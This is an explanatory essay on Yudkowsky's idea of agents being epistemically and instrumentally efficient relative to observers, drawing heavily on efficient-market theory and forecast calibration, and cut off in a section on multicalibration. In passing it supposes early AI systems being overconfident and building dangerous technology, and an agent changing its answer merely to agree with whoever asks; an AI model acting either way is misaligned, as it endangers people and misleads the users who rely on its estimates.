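# Epistemic and instrumental efficiency: when an agent makes no errors that people can predict

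## What it means for an agent to be efficient relative to an observer

An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it makes no errors there that the observer can systematically predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence, gives this definition in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). He borrowed the word "efficient" from economics, where the efficient-market hypothesis holds that nobody can reliably predict which way a heavily traded price is wrong. Epistemic efficiency applies to an agent's estimates, and instrumental efficiency applies to its choices.

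An efficient agent can fall far short of an ideal reasoner. In decision theory, the ideal reasoner gives every possible outcome of every option a probability, and also a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an option $a$ is the average of the utilities of its outcomes $o$, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

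A gamble worth 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 3, so an ideal reasoner would choose it over a guaranteed 2 but not over a guaranteed 4. No physical agent can run this calculation over everything it might do. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s that human decision-making is at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to such global rationality. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this line when it introduces his idea of bounded rationality. On Simon's view, a decision should be judged relative to the constraints the agent faced when making it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this view to AI agents, with information, time and resources as the constraints.

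Yudkowsky measures an agent against the ability of an observer. A beginner who plays the best chess that ten seconds a move and a month of practice allow fully meets Simon's standard, but any stronger player can still predict the beginner's blunders. A chess program that wastes nine tenths of its computing time does badly by Simon's standard, but it may still never make a move that a beginner could correct.

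### Large errors and predictable errors

Yudkowsky's standard example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. People shouldn't assume that a superintelligence, a machine at least as good as every human at every cognitive task, knows this number exactly. The Sun has about $10^{57}$ hydrogen atoms, so an estimate that is off by 10% is off by about $10^{56}$ atoms. But according to Yudkowsky, people also shouldn't believe they can tell beforehand that the machine's estimate will be 10% too high. In a version of the example in Arbital's *Superintelligent*, someone expects the machine to guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. If that is a good reason to adjust the estimate, the machine can think of it too.

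An estimator can make large errors and still be efficient relative to an observer, as long as the observer can't predict them. Suppose one estimator misses by about 30%, as often above the truth as below it, with no pattern the observer can find. A second misses by only 2%, but always on the low side, and the observer knows this. Although the second is far more accurate, the observer can improve its estimates by raising each one by about 2%. The observer has no way to improve the first estimator's figures, so only the first is efficient relative to this observer. The second has a directional bias, which is an error whose sign the observer can predict.

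Yudkowsky gives the definition in words. As a formula, let $X$ be the true value, $\hat X$ the agent's estimate, and $I_O$ everything the observer $O$ knows, including the agent's estimate. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to $O$ if, for every quantity in the domain,

$$\mathbb{E}_O[\,X-\hat X \mid I_O\,]=0$$

After hearing the agent's estimate, the observer's expected value for the true quantity is then the estimate itself. This requires the agent's errors to average out to zero given what the observer knows. Suppose an agent overestimates the hydrogen in small stars and underestimates it in large ones, so that its errors average out to zero over all stars. An observer who knows a star's size can still predict the sign of the error, so the agent is not efficient relative to that observer.

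The formula also covers probabilities, if $X$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not. It then requires more than calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. In a city where it rains on half the days of the year, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but anyone who knows when the wet season begins can make better forecasts.

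To show that an agent is inefficient, an observer has to predict the sign of its average error, not the sign of its most likely error. For example, a lottery ticket with a one in a thousand chance of paying $1,000 is worth $1 on average. If an agent values such tickets at $1, an observer can predict that any given ticket will turn out to be overvalued, and will be right about 999 of every thousand. But the observer gains nothing by marking the tickets down, because the one winner makes up for all the losers, so the agent is efficient under the formula. Yudkowsky warns about the reverse case, in which traders make steady money by selling options but may lose all of it in one rare bad month.

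### Choices that the observer cannot improve on

Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to action. The agent's strategy must do at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of, even if the observer finds those preferences absurd. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its strategy is judged only by how many paperclips it produces.

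Write $U_A$ for the agent's utility, $a^*$ for the option it chose, and $N_O$ for the set of options that the observer can name and the agent could have taken. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_O[\,U_A \mid a^*, I_O\,]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_O[\,U_A \mid a, I_O\,]\quad\text{for every } a \in N_O$$

This inequality is mainly useful for ruling out predictions about what an agent will do. Suppose someone argues that a paperclip maximizer would follow plan X and get a million paperclips, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which would get two million. If the maximizer is efficient relative to the listener, it will very probably not follow X. It won't necessarily choose Y either, because there may be a better plan Z that neither person has thought of.

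If the agent follows X after all, Yudkowsky says, then either Y had a flaw that the listener missed or X was worth more than it seemed. The observer's expectations in the formula take into account what the agent chose, so learning of the choice can change them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A move that surprises Deep Blue's opponent should raise the opponent's estimate of Deep Blue's chances.

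But an observer who always reasons that way can never catch the agent in a mistake. They will interpret every blunder as a good move they don't understand, so their claim that the agent is efficient is no longer about the agent.

### Stating a claim that could be false

To keep the claim open to refutation, whoever makes it has to settle several things before looking at the results.

- The domain. "Chess" might mean the engine's moves or its numerical evaluations of positions, and it might or might not include bizarre positions that no ordinary game would reach.
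- The observer class, which means the people, their tools and the time they have.
- The information on each side. An astronomer who knows that a technician mistyped the star's distance can correct the agent's estimate without reasoning any better than the agent. Either the agent gets this side information too, or the claim has to say that the agent can do without it.
- Whether the observer must name the error beforehand. On Yudkowsky's definition the answer is yes. Being sure that an engine will go wrong somewhere in its next thousand moves does not count, and neither does finding the losing move after the game.
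- The margin. An observer who can improve an estimate by a millionth has refuted the exact formula and very little else.

Yudkowsky's own examples nearly all come with a margin, usually 10%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) puts one into the mathematics. There an observer is trying to work out what a boundedly rational AI will refuse to do, knowing only how it has behaved so far. The observer can rule out an option $d^*$ only if some alternative $d$ beats it by more than a threshold $\lambda$, and does so under every internal model of the world $M$ that fits the evidence:

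$$\min_{M}\big(\mathbb{E}_M[Y \mid d]-\mathbb{E}_M[Y \mid d^*]\big)>\lambda$$

Here $Y$ is what the AI is trying to increase. The expectations are the AI's own, so this test is stricter than the observer thinking that $d$ is better. If the AI lacks a fact that the observer has, it may reasonably choose the option that the observer would have rejected.

Chess shows how much efficiency depends on the observer. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives rough Elo ratings of 1500 for an average serious player, 2837 for the best human and about 3700 for the best engines. The Elo scale converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, though comparisons between engines and people are loose because they mostly play in separate pools. For an engine rated 3300, between the best human and the best engines, the claim of efficiency is that in positions from ordinary games, the observer,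 looking at the same board, cannot improve the engine's results by naming better moves before it plays.

The claim holds for a club player rated 1500. By the Elo formula, such a player would score about one point in 32,000 games against the engine, a figure that shouldn't be taken literally but shows how large the gap is. The claim is about moves, though, and the player may sometimes be right about a move when the engine is wrong. Suppose the player disagrees with the engine in 200 positions and is right in five. Overriding the engine all 200 times would still be a disaster, and the player can't tell which five disagreements are correct. This is why the definition includes the word "systematically". Yudkowsky advises ordinary players to treat a modern program as efficient relative to themselves, and to explain each of its moves only as the one with the best chance of winning.

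A grandmaster with hours to think is a different observer, one Yudkowsky explicitly leaves out of the advice. The best human would score six or seven points in a hundred games against the 3300 engine, but that is little evidence about whether a grandmaster could find an improvement in one chosen position after an afternoon's work. Yudkowsky's two statements on this do not quite agree. The entry on efficiency says that modern programs have not reached the point where every move that looks like a mistake must be secretly clever. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a ladder of ability levels, puts computer chess at "superhuman" in 2006 and at roughly "efficient" in 2016, on the grounds that teams of a human and a machine had begun to lose to machines alone. A note on the 2016 date asks readers for a citation. Whether the engine is efficient relative to this grandmaster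 is therefore in doubt, and only a count of actual corrections could settle it.

If the grandmaster has a 3700-rated engine, that engine should score about 91 points in a hundred games against the weaker one, and wherever the two disagree, the grandmaster can use it to propose a move before the weaker one has played. The weaker engine is then no longer efficient relative to the grandmaster, although the grandmaster has become no better at chess. Anyone who calls an AI "efficient relative to humanity" therefore has to say whether humans may use their own software.

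### Why neither half guarantees the other

Good estimates do not produce good plans by themselves. Yudkowsky's example is the asset market, which may price a company about as well as anybody can but doesn't choose strategies. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on trading to get the market to design a liquid-fluoride thorium reactor at least as good as any a human had already thought of. The market only evaluates options that people have come up with.

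An agent can also be instrumentally efficient relative to an observer but epistemically inefficient. Suppose a chess engine chooses its moves perfectly but overrates every position by half a pawn. An observer can predict the direction of the error in every evaluation. The error doesn't affect the engine's moves, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which move scores highest.

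Yudkowsky also gives a precondition for each kind of efficiency. To be epistemically efficient, the agent must be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any the observers use. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that only the observers could consider, they would predict better than the agent. To be instrumentally efficient, the agent must be able to think of every useful strategy that the observers can.

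Epistemic efficiency implies instrumental efficiency under two extra assumptions. The first is that the agent has considered every option the observer can name, so it has an estimate $\hat V(a)$ of the utility of each. The second is that it acts on these estimates, choosing an option whose estimate is at least as high as all of them. If the estimates are epistemically efficient, the observer's own expected utility for each option equals $\hat V(a)$, and the inequality for instrumental efficiency follows by substitution. The first assumption fails for a well-informed agent that doesn't think of some of the observer's options, and the second fails for a person who knows exactly how much exercise would help but doesn't exercise.

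### Would a superintelligence correct every bias it knew of?

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be epistemically efficient because it could follow any reasoning that would let a person foresee its overestimate, and could then correct the estimate itself. A reader's comment under the Arbital entry turns this into a short proof by contradiction. An AI would correct any bias it knew about, and a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If humans could predict such an error, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have removed it.

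The proof has a gap, because an agent can be better than humans at predicting its own errors without predicting every error that humans can predict. A machine that foresees 95 of its 100 errors is much better at the task than people who foresee ten, but one of those ten may be among the five it missed. Arbital's ladder of ability levels allows for this, since an AI with strange weak spots can play far above all human masters and still make moves that they recognise as wrong.

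Yudkowsky's own version does not have this gap, since it covers any train of thought a person could use. But a train of thought needs premises, and the person may have some that the machine lacks. However intelligent the machine is, it can't get the star's distance right if its only figure is the technician's typing error and nothing else in the data reveals the mistake. The machine must also have the thought. To discover a bias in its own estimates, it has to look for one, and it needs either some record of how earlier estimates turned out or enough insight into its own workings to see the bias directly. This is easy, and the argument is strong, for questions that the machine answers thousands of times with quick feedback. On a question that it has barely considered, it may never use its ability to find the bias.

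Correcting a known bias may also do an agent more harm than good. On the forum LessWrong, Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, warned that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society might be overconfident, and might build dangerous technology because it looked safe to them. One commenter answered that any agent capable enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct for it. A second agreed that the agent would notice but doubted that it would correct the fault, since doing so might damage its other abilities by more than the correction was worth. This commenter added that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about superintelligences, so the second commenter could accept it and still be right about the systems that come first. The premise that an agent corrects every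 bias it knows of is safe only where corrections have almost no downside.

### Corporations, and Christiano's objection

People sometimes say that companies are already superintelligences. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) claimed more mildly that corporations are artificial creatures that already act in society as intelligent agents, and thought the risk of a robot takeover very small by comparison. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

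Yudkowsky argues that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are not efficient. If somebody says that a company could get 10% more of whatever it is plausibly trying to maximize, such as its future cash flows discounted for delay, by doing something differently, a listener cannot dismiss the claim out of hand the way an economist would dismiss an uncle's secret for predicting share prices. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many traders had thought foolish for years. The traders saw the error but could not make money by correcting it, so it stayed. The share price may have accurately reflected the value of a badly run company all along, so an efficient share price does not imply an efficient company.

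He also argues that if companies were instrumentally efficient at whatever somebody paid them to do, a well-drafted contract would be enough to get the best nuclear plant that humans can imagine. Standard economic theory does not predict this, and nobody doubts economic historians when they report obvious corporate mistakes.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted most of this in a comment under the entry but asked why it mattered. Being efficient relative to humans means, roughly, being smarter than they are in every way, whereas discussions of AI risk usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. Christiano did not think that the safety problem or the economic value changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. In his view, the only change is in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. He called this notion of superintelligence "a sufficient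 condition for lots of interesting phenomena" and a necessary condition for almost none. Denying that corporations meet it therefore does little to weaken the analogy between corporations and AI. Christiano thought that people reason better about AI when they picture an idealized corporation rather than an idealized human, and that many solutions to the alignment problem for AI would carry over to organizations.

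Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible to expect from enough cognitive power, that market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents, and that the concept helps to separate the important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. It is also a short answer to anyone who says that a powerful AI will do X to get Y when a human can think of a better way to get Y. He conceded that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* likewise lists efficiency relative to human civilization as sufficient "(though not necessary)" for an AI to use any tactic a human can think of. A comment on that page adds that Yudkowsky often locates the hard safety problems in agents that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

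Yudkowsky replied that an AI that is not efficient in any domain is irrelevant, since it must not even be able to play superhuman chess. This is true only relative to weaker observers, such as the club player, because by the dates on his own ladder, computers played superhuman chess for about ten years before human advice stopped helping them.

In his comment, Christiano made a weaker assumption of this kind. For his own safety research, he was willing to suppose, at least as a first step, that an AI is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate. He said that assuming an agent is smarter in every way only makes the safety problem easier, and he attributed many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky about safety to his willingness to make such an assumption.

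## Market prices as the model case

Share prices are the best-studied example of estimates that almost nobody can reliably improve on. Yudkowsky uses them as his main comparison on Arbital. His benchmark is the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. He writes that anyone who thinks they can repeatedly predict 10% changes in these companies' share prices a month ahead is mistaken, and that any economic theory that requires such predictions is wrong.

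The economist Eugene Fama gave the standard definition in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He noted that this is too general to test, so he asked what profit a trader who had the information could expect to make.

### How competition removes a predictable profit

Suppose everybody knows that a share now trading at $100 will trade at $110 in a month, and that the normal return on a share of this kind is 1% a month. At $100 the share offers ten times the normal return, so traders buy it, and their buying raises the price. They stop when the share offers only the normal return, which happens at

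$$\frac{110}{1.01}\approx 108.91$$

The price rises by almost 9% today, which shrinks next month's predictable rise from 10% to 1%. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains more generally that when traders see a signal of high future value, they bid the price up until it fully reflects the signal.

Now suppose that the share will be worth either $130 or $90 in a month, with equal probability. The average is still $110, so if the extra risk doesn't change the normal return, traders still bid the price to $108.91. A month later, that price will turn out to have been wrong by about $20, but nobody could have predicted in which direction.

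Paul Samuelson proved a general result of this kind for futures contracts, in which a buyer and a seller agree today on the price of something like wheat that the seller will deliver later. Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), showed that changes in such a price are uncorrelated with earlier changes. Delcey (2019), in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, sets out the argument. Samuelson assumed that competition makes the contract's price $Y_t$ equal to the expected final price of the wheat, $P_T$, given the market's information $I_t$:

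$$Y_t=\mathbb{E}[\,P_T\mid I_t\,]$$

The rest is probability theory. Tomorrow's price will be tomorrow's expectation, and the average of tomorrow's possible expectations, as seen from today, is today's expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y_{t+1}\mid I_t\,]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[P_T\mid I_{t+1}]\,\big|\,I_t\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[\,P_T\mid I_t\,]=Y_t$$

Suppose wheat will sell for $8 after a drought and $6 otherwise, and the chance of drought is 50%. A contract for the wheat costs $7 today. Tomorrow's weather forecast will move the chance of drought to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability, so the contract will cost either $7.40 or $6.60. The price is certain to move, but its expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

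The second step doesn't require a market. If a single forecaster uses its information correctly and forgets nothing, its revisions should be just as unpredictable. If an observer can tell that the forecaster's estimate will be higher next week on average, the estimate is too low now.

Fama's version covers shares, which normally rise over time. Let $\Phi_t$ be the information at time $t$, and let $x_{t+1}$ be the difference between the next price and the price that the information led traders to expect. Then

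$$x_{t+1}=p_{t+1}-\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1}\mid\Phi_t\,],\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,x_{t+1}\mid\Phi_t\,]=0$$

This is the formula for epistemic efficiency, with the market's expected price in place of the agent's estimate. It implies that no trading system based on $\Phi_t$ alone has a positive expected excess profit. If the system's rule is to hold $\alpha(\Phi_t)$ shares, the expected excess profit is $\alpha(\Phi_t)$ times zero.

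Fama argued that efficient prices can depart from a random walk, although people often say they must follow one. In a random walk, each price change is independent of everything before it. But a trader may know from last week's prices that next week will be turbulent without knowing whether prices will rise or fall. The average excess return is still zero in that case, even though the spread of returns is predictable.

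Trading and research also cost money. Michael Jensen allowed for this in 1978 by defining a market as efficient relative to a set of information if nobody can profit, after all costs, from trading on that information. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, called such a version economically more sensible than his own and said that the extreme version, which assumes no costs, is surely false. He kept the extreme version as a benchmark so that readers could decide for themselves which costs were reasonable.

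In the example of the $110 share, suppose that buying and later selling costs 50 cents in total. Traders then stop buying at $108.42, because the remaining gain wouldn't cover their costs. The price is efficient in Jensen's sense, even though everybody can see that the share is about 50 cents too cheap. A claim that an agent is efficient needs a margin too, like the one that trading costs provide here.

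### Prices that are far from value

A price can be far from a share's true value for years and still be almost impossible to predict from month to month. Fama describes simple models of this by the economists Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers. Suppose a share's true value is always $100, but enthusiastic buyers have pushed its price to $130. Each month the price closes 2% of the gap on average, which is 60 cents at first, but it also moves randomly by about $6 in either direction.

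Someone who knows the true value can predict that the price will fall by 60 cents next month, on average, but the price's random monthly movement is ten times as large. Even if the gap stayed at $30, they would have to bet for about 400 months, or 33 years, before their average gain was two standard errors above zero. Over five years, the gap should shrink from $30 to about $9, an expected fall of $21. Relative to someone who knows the value, the price is efficient for nearly all practical purposes over a month but clearly inefficient over five years. This kind of error is compatible with Yudkowsky's benchmark, a 10% change within one month.

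The historical evidence on such long swings is weak, partly because even sixty years of data contain only a dozen separate five-year periods. Fama and Kenneth French found that American share portfolios from 1926 to 1985 tended to reverse their gains and losses over three to five years, with correlations of about −0.25 to −0.4 between successive periods. When they left out 1926 to 1940, the strong reversals disappeared.

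*The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, rates the theory's prediction that fund managers cannot systematically beat the market as approximately true. It also reports that asset prices sometimes appear significantly misaligned for extended periods. Both findings can hold because a manager who thinks prices are too high still has to know when they will fall.

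### Why no test of efficiency stands alone

The $110 example assumed a normal return of 1% a month, but nobody knows what the normal return actually is. People dislike risk, so they usually pay less for a risky share than for a safe bond with the same average payout. An observer can therefore predict that shares will do better than bonds on average, without finding a mistake in their prices.

Suppose the shares of small companies return 1.2% a month, when a theory of risk implies 1%. Traders may be underpricing the shares, or the shares may be riskier than the theory implies, so that the extra 0.2% is fair compensation for the risk. We can't tell which from the returns alone. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem, because every test of market efficiency is also a test of some model of what returns should be. He expects it will probably always prevent precise conclusions about how efficient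 markets are.

In Joseph Walker's podcast interview *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama said that models of normal returns tend to look good for about ten years, until researchers find patterns the models cannot explain. He also called momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for a short time, an embarrassment for market efficiency. Momentum moves from share to share too quickly for differences in risk to explain it.

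Short periods reduce the problem. A normal return of 1% a month is about 0.05% per trading day. If a share price jumps 5% on the day the company announces its profits, it hardly matters whether the normal return was 0.04% or 0.06%. Researchers can then check whether the price keeps drifting in the days after the announcement. Fama considered these studies the most direct evidence on efficiency and thought they mostly supported it.

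A rain forecast is easier to test than a share price, because rain either falls or doesn't and the forecast includes no payment for risk. But the joint-hypothesis problem arises again when an observer judges an agent's choices, because testing whether the agent chose badly by its own preferences also tests the observer's theory of those preferences. If a supposed paperclip maximizer passes up a chance to make more paperclips, it may have made a mistake, or it may want something other than paperclips.

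### Why some errors have to remain

If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would earn anything by finding things out. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) proves this using a model in which traders can pay a cost $c$ to learn something about a share's future return, while the others see only the price. When informed traders learn good news, they buy and the price rises, which reveals part of the news to everyone else. The price doesn't reveal all of it, because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price.

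Traders keep switching between paying and not paying until both choices are equally attractive. If $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know, then at that point

$$1-\rho^2=\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

Here $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk, and $n$ is the variance in the return that they can pay to learn about, divided by the variance that nobody can predict. With $n=1$ and $ac=0.05$, the price does not reflect about 10.5% of the variation in what informed traders know. Halving the cost $c$ reduces this to about 5%.

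More random noise hides the informed traders' knowledge better, which makes that knowledge more profitable, so more traders pay for it. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so the amount of noise does not appear in the formula. But with no noise at all, the market has no stable state, provided the information is cheap enough to be worth buying. If some traders pay for information, the price reveals everything they learn, so each of them would do better to stop paying. Once nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and somebody would gain by starting again. Black (1986) wrote that noise makes financial markets possible but also makes them imperfect.

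An error can also survive when many traders know about it. To profit from an overpriced share, a trader has to sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and buying it back later. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* (1979) points out that under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, the lender kept the money from the sale and paid no interest on it. A short seller could therefore profit only if the share's total return was below zero. In the $110 example, a price of $109.50 is too high, because the share will return less than 0.5% over the month instead of 1%. But a trader who sells short at $109.50 and buys back at $110 loses 50 cents.

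Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Even a trader who is right can go bankrupt if other people's enthusiasm drives a bad price further from value. Many traders also invest other people's money. Suppose a fund shorts a share at $130 when it is worth $100, and the price then climbs to $160. The fund's clients see a loss of $30 a share and may withdraw their money, which would force the fund to buy back at $160, when the bet is most attractive.

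### Efficient for whom?

In the interview with Walker, Fama said it is better to ask "who is it efficient for?" than to ask how efficient markets are. Company insiders often know things that will change the share price, so the price is not efficient relative to them. He thought very few professional investors have information that prices don't already reflect, and he regarded the market as efficient for the general public.

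He also warned against identifying skilled investors by their past results. Ten thousand coin tosses will contain some long runs of heads, and thousands of fund managers will include some with long runs of good years. When researchers picked out past winners and tracked their later results, most no longer looked like winners. Yudkowsky's definition likewise requires the observer to name the error before the price moves.

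Two traders with the same information may also differ in how much computing they can do with it. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, define a market as efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy limited to those resources can make a profit. They study traders who remember only the last $m$ returns. Suppose a share's daily returns repeat the pattern −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two days and has just seen −1, 1 should bet on a fall, but will be wrong one time in three. A trader who remembers five days can predict the direction every day.

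They also prove that for every memory length, there is a market that a trader with that memory cannot beat but a trader with one more day of memory can. For a memory of two days, the market repeats a four-day pattern. Fresh tosses of a fair coin set each of the first three returns to +1 or −1, and the fourth return is the product of those three. Any two of the first three returns carry no information about the fourth, so a trader with a two-day memory can do no better than chance. A trader with a three-day memory can predict every fourth return by multiplying the previous three. The prices are public, but a weaker trader's failure to beat the market is no evidence that a stronger one will fail too.

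The weaker traders can even create opportunities for stronger ones. In the model, a correct guess moves that day's return towards zero and a wrong guess moves it away. A trader with a short memory may therefore remove one pattern and leave another that it cannot see. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that a trader with a longer memory can sometimes earn more in the resulting market than in the original. The proof uses an artificial market in which traders act one after another, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

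### What happens after researchers publish a pattern

Finance researchers keep publishing patterns that seem to predict returns, which makes real markets an unusual test. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most of them, they constructed a hypothetical portfolio by buying the fifth of shares ranked highest by the predictor and selling short the fifth ranked lowest. They compared the portfolios' monthly returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

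The comparison also helps with the joint-hypothesis problem. If a pattern was a statistical accident, it should vanish once the original data end, even before publication. If it was a fair reward for risk, publication should make no difference, since investors will still want payment for the risk. If it was a mispricing, traders who read the study should start to remove it.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
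|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After the data, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself over time, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the average returns. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that statistical accidents could explain, because some traders probably learned of the patterns before publication. They estimate that traders who learned from the publications caused at least the other 32 percentage points of the decline.

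Other results fit this explanation. After publication, people traded the shares in these portfolios more, and short selling increased in the shares that the predictors ranked low relative to those they ranked high. Returns fell less for predictors that relied on risky or hard-to-trade shares, where limits to arbitrage should matter most. But by the regression estimate, the average predictor still earned about 0.25% a month after publication, or 3% a year, before trading costs. For many traders, those costs may use up most of the return.

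*Why and how systematic strategies decay* extends this work to risk-adjusted performance. The share of performance that a pattern loses outside the original data rises by about five percentage points with each later year of publication. Faster trading by funds could explain this, but so could researchers searching the same data harder and finding more patterns that arose by chance. Several of the other best predictors of the decline relate to this kind of overfitting.

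Better software, including AI, could make prices harder to predict by finding patterns sooner, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Fama told Walker that markets already looked very efficient when he wrote his thesis in 1963, and that he wasn't sure there was any evidence that they had become more or less efficient since. Part of the difficulty, according to Timmermann and Granger's *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (2002), is that stable patterns "self-destruct" once many investors find them, so the market keeps changing in response to research.

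### Where an agent differs from a market

Anyone can make money by correcting a mispriced share, without permission from whoever set the price. There is usually no such reward for correcting an agent's mistaken estimate. If an observer publishes a reliable way to improve a weather model's forecasts, the model will go on making the same errors until somebody changes it. An agent therefore needs another source of correction, such as training on the outcomes of its forecasts. In logical induction, a mathematical method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, the reasoner simulates traders who try to profit from its mistakes. Without some such source of correction, the success of markets is little reason to expect an agent to be efficient.

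Markets also gather information from the people who observe them, because when someone trades on private knowledge, some of it enters the price. An agent doesn't learn what its observer knows unless somebody tells it. The economist Burton Malkiel, quoted in Franzoni's lecture slides (2026), defines a market as efficient with respect to some information if revealing it to all participants would leave prices unchanged. An observer could test an agent in a similar way, by showing it a fact or an argument and seeing whether its estimate moves. If the new estimate is reliably better, the old one left out something useful. The observer has to check that it is better, because an agent may change its answer merely to agree with whoever is asking.

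In other ways an agent is easier to test than a market. An observer who thinks the agent's estimates are 2% too low can write down corrected ones and compare both sets with the outcomes, without the borrowing or trading costs that betting against a market price can involve. An error too small to cover the cost of trading on it can persist in a market, but it can still count against an agent.

Market prices don't come up with plans, so the analogy supports claims about an agent's estimates but not about its strategies. At most, prices could help people choose among plans they already have. Yudkowsky notes that a company could in principle set up markets that price its shares conditional on each of several plans, then pick the plan with the highest share price, but that most companies don't even run internal prediction markets.

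Even for estimates, a price that people can't profit from is not necessarily a good one. Samuelson warned that his theorem "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well". Charron (2017), in *Inefficient Debate*, makes a similar distinction. Investors care whether they can beat the market, but a regulator needs to know whether the market's valuations are the best ones, which doesn't follow from investors being unable to beat it.

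Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) applies this distinction to institutions. House prices in a city may be predictably too high, but someone who sees this cannot easily sell houses short, so the error persists without offering anyone a profit. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight and was costing the country enormous sums. The officials who could change the policy had little to gain personally from doing so, and the outsiders who saw the mistake could not correct it or profit from it. In the book's terms, a system is adequate only if it takes the easy opportunities to do good, and the difficulty of making money from its mistakes is not evidence that it does so.

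## Testing predictions against a limited class of tests

The formula for epistemic efficiency covers everything the observer knows, and nobody could write all of that down. It becomes checkable once the observer lists the tests they would actually run. Limiting a trader to the last few days of returns made market efficiency checkable in this way, and a similar list works for any forecaster whose predictions can be compared with outcomes.

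Calibration is the best-known test, but a weak one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 200 days, and it rains on 140 of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But an observer with a barometer notices that the pressure fell on 100 of those days, and that it rained on 85 of them and on only 55 of the others, so the 70% forecast was too low when the pressure fell and too high when it didn't.

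Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The observer buys a ticket whenever the pressure falls and makes an average of 85 − 70 = 15 cents a day. On the other days the observer sells a ticket and makes an average of 70 − 55 = 15 cents. The total profit over the 200 days is $30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the barometer were useless, a difference of 30 percentage points in how often it rained on the two sets of days would be more than four standard errors.

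The barometer also improves the forecasts' Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower scores are better. The forecaster gets

$$0.7\times 0.3^2+0.3\times 0.7^2=0.21$$

If the observer instead forecasts 85% when the pressure falls and 55% otherwise, the score is

$$\tfrac12(0.85\times 0.15)+\tfrac12(0.55\times 0.45)=0.1875$$

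*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) restates a classic result that splits the Brier score into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Both sets of forecasts have a calibration score of zero, so the whole improvement of 0.0225 is in refinement, which a calibration test doesn't measure.

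### Calibration within every listed group

The obvious remedy is to test calibration separately on the days when the pressure fell. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) generalized this remedy into a condition they called multicalibration. Their motive was fairness. A bank's model could be calibrated for a poor district as a whole by giving every resident the same low chance of repaying a loan, but residents who would have repaid would then be denied loans.

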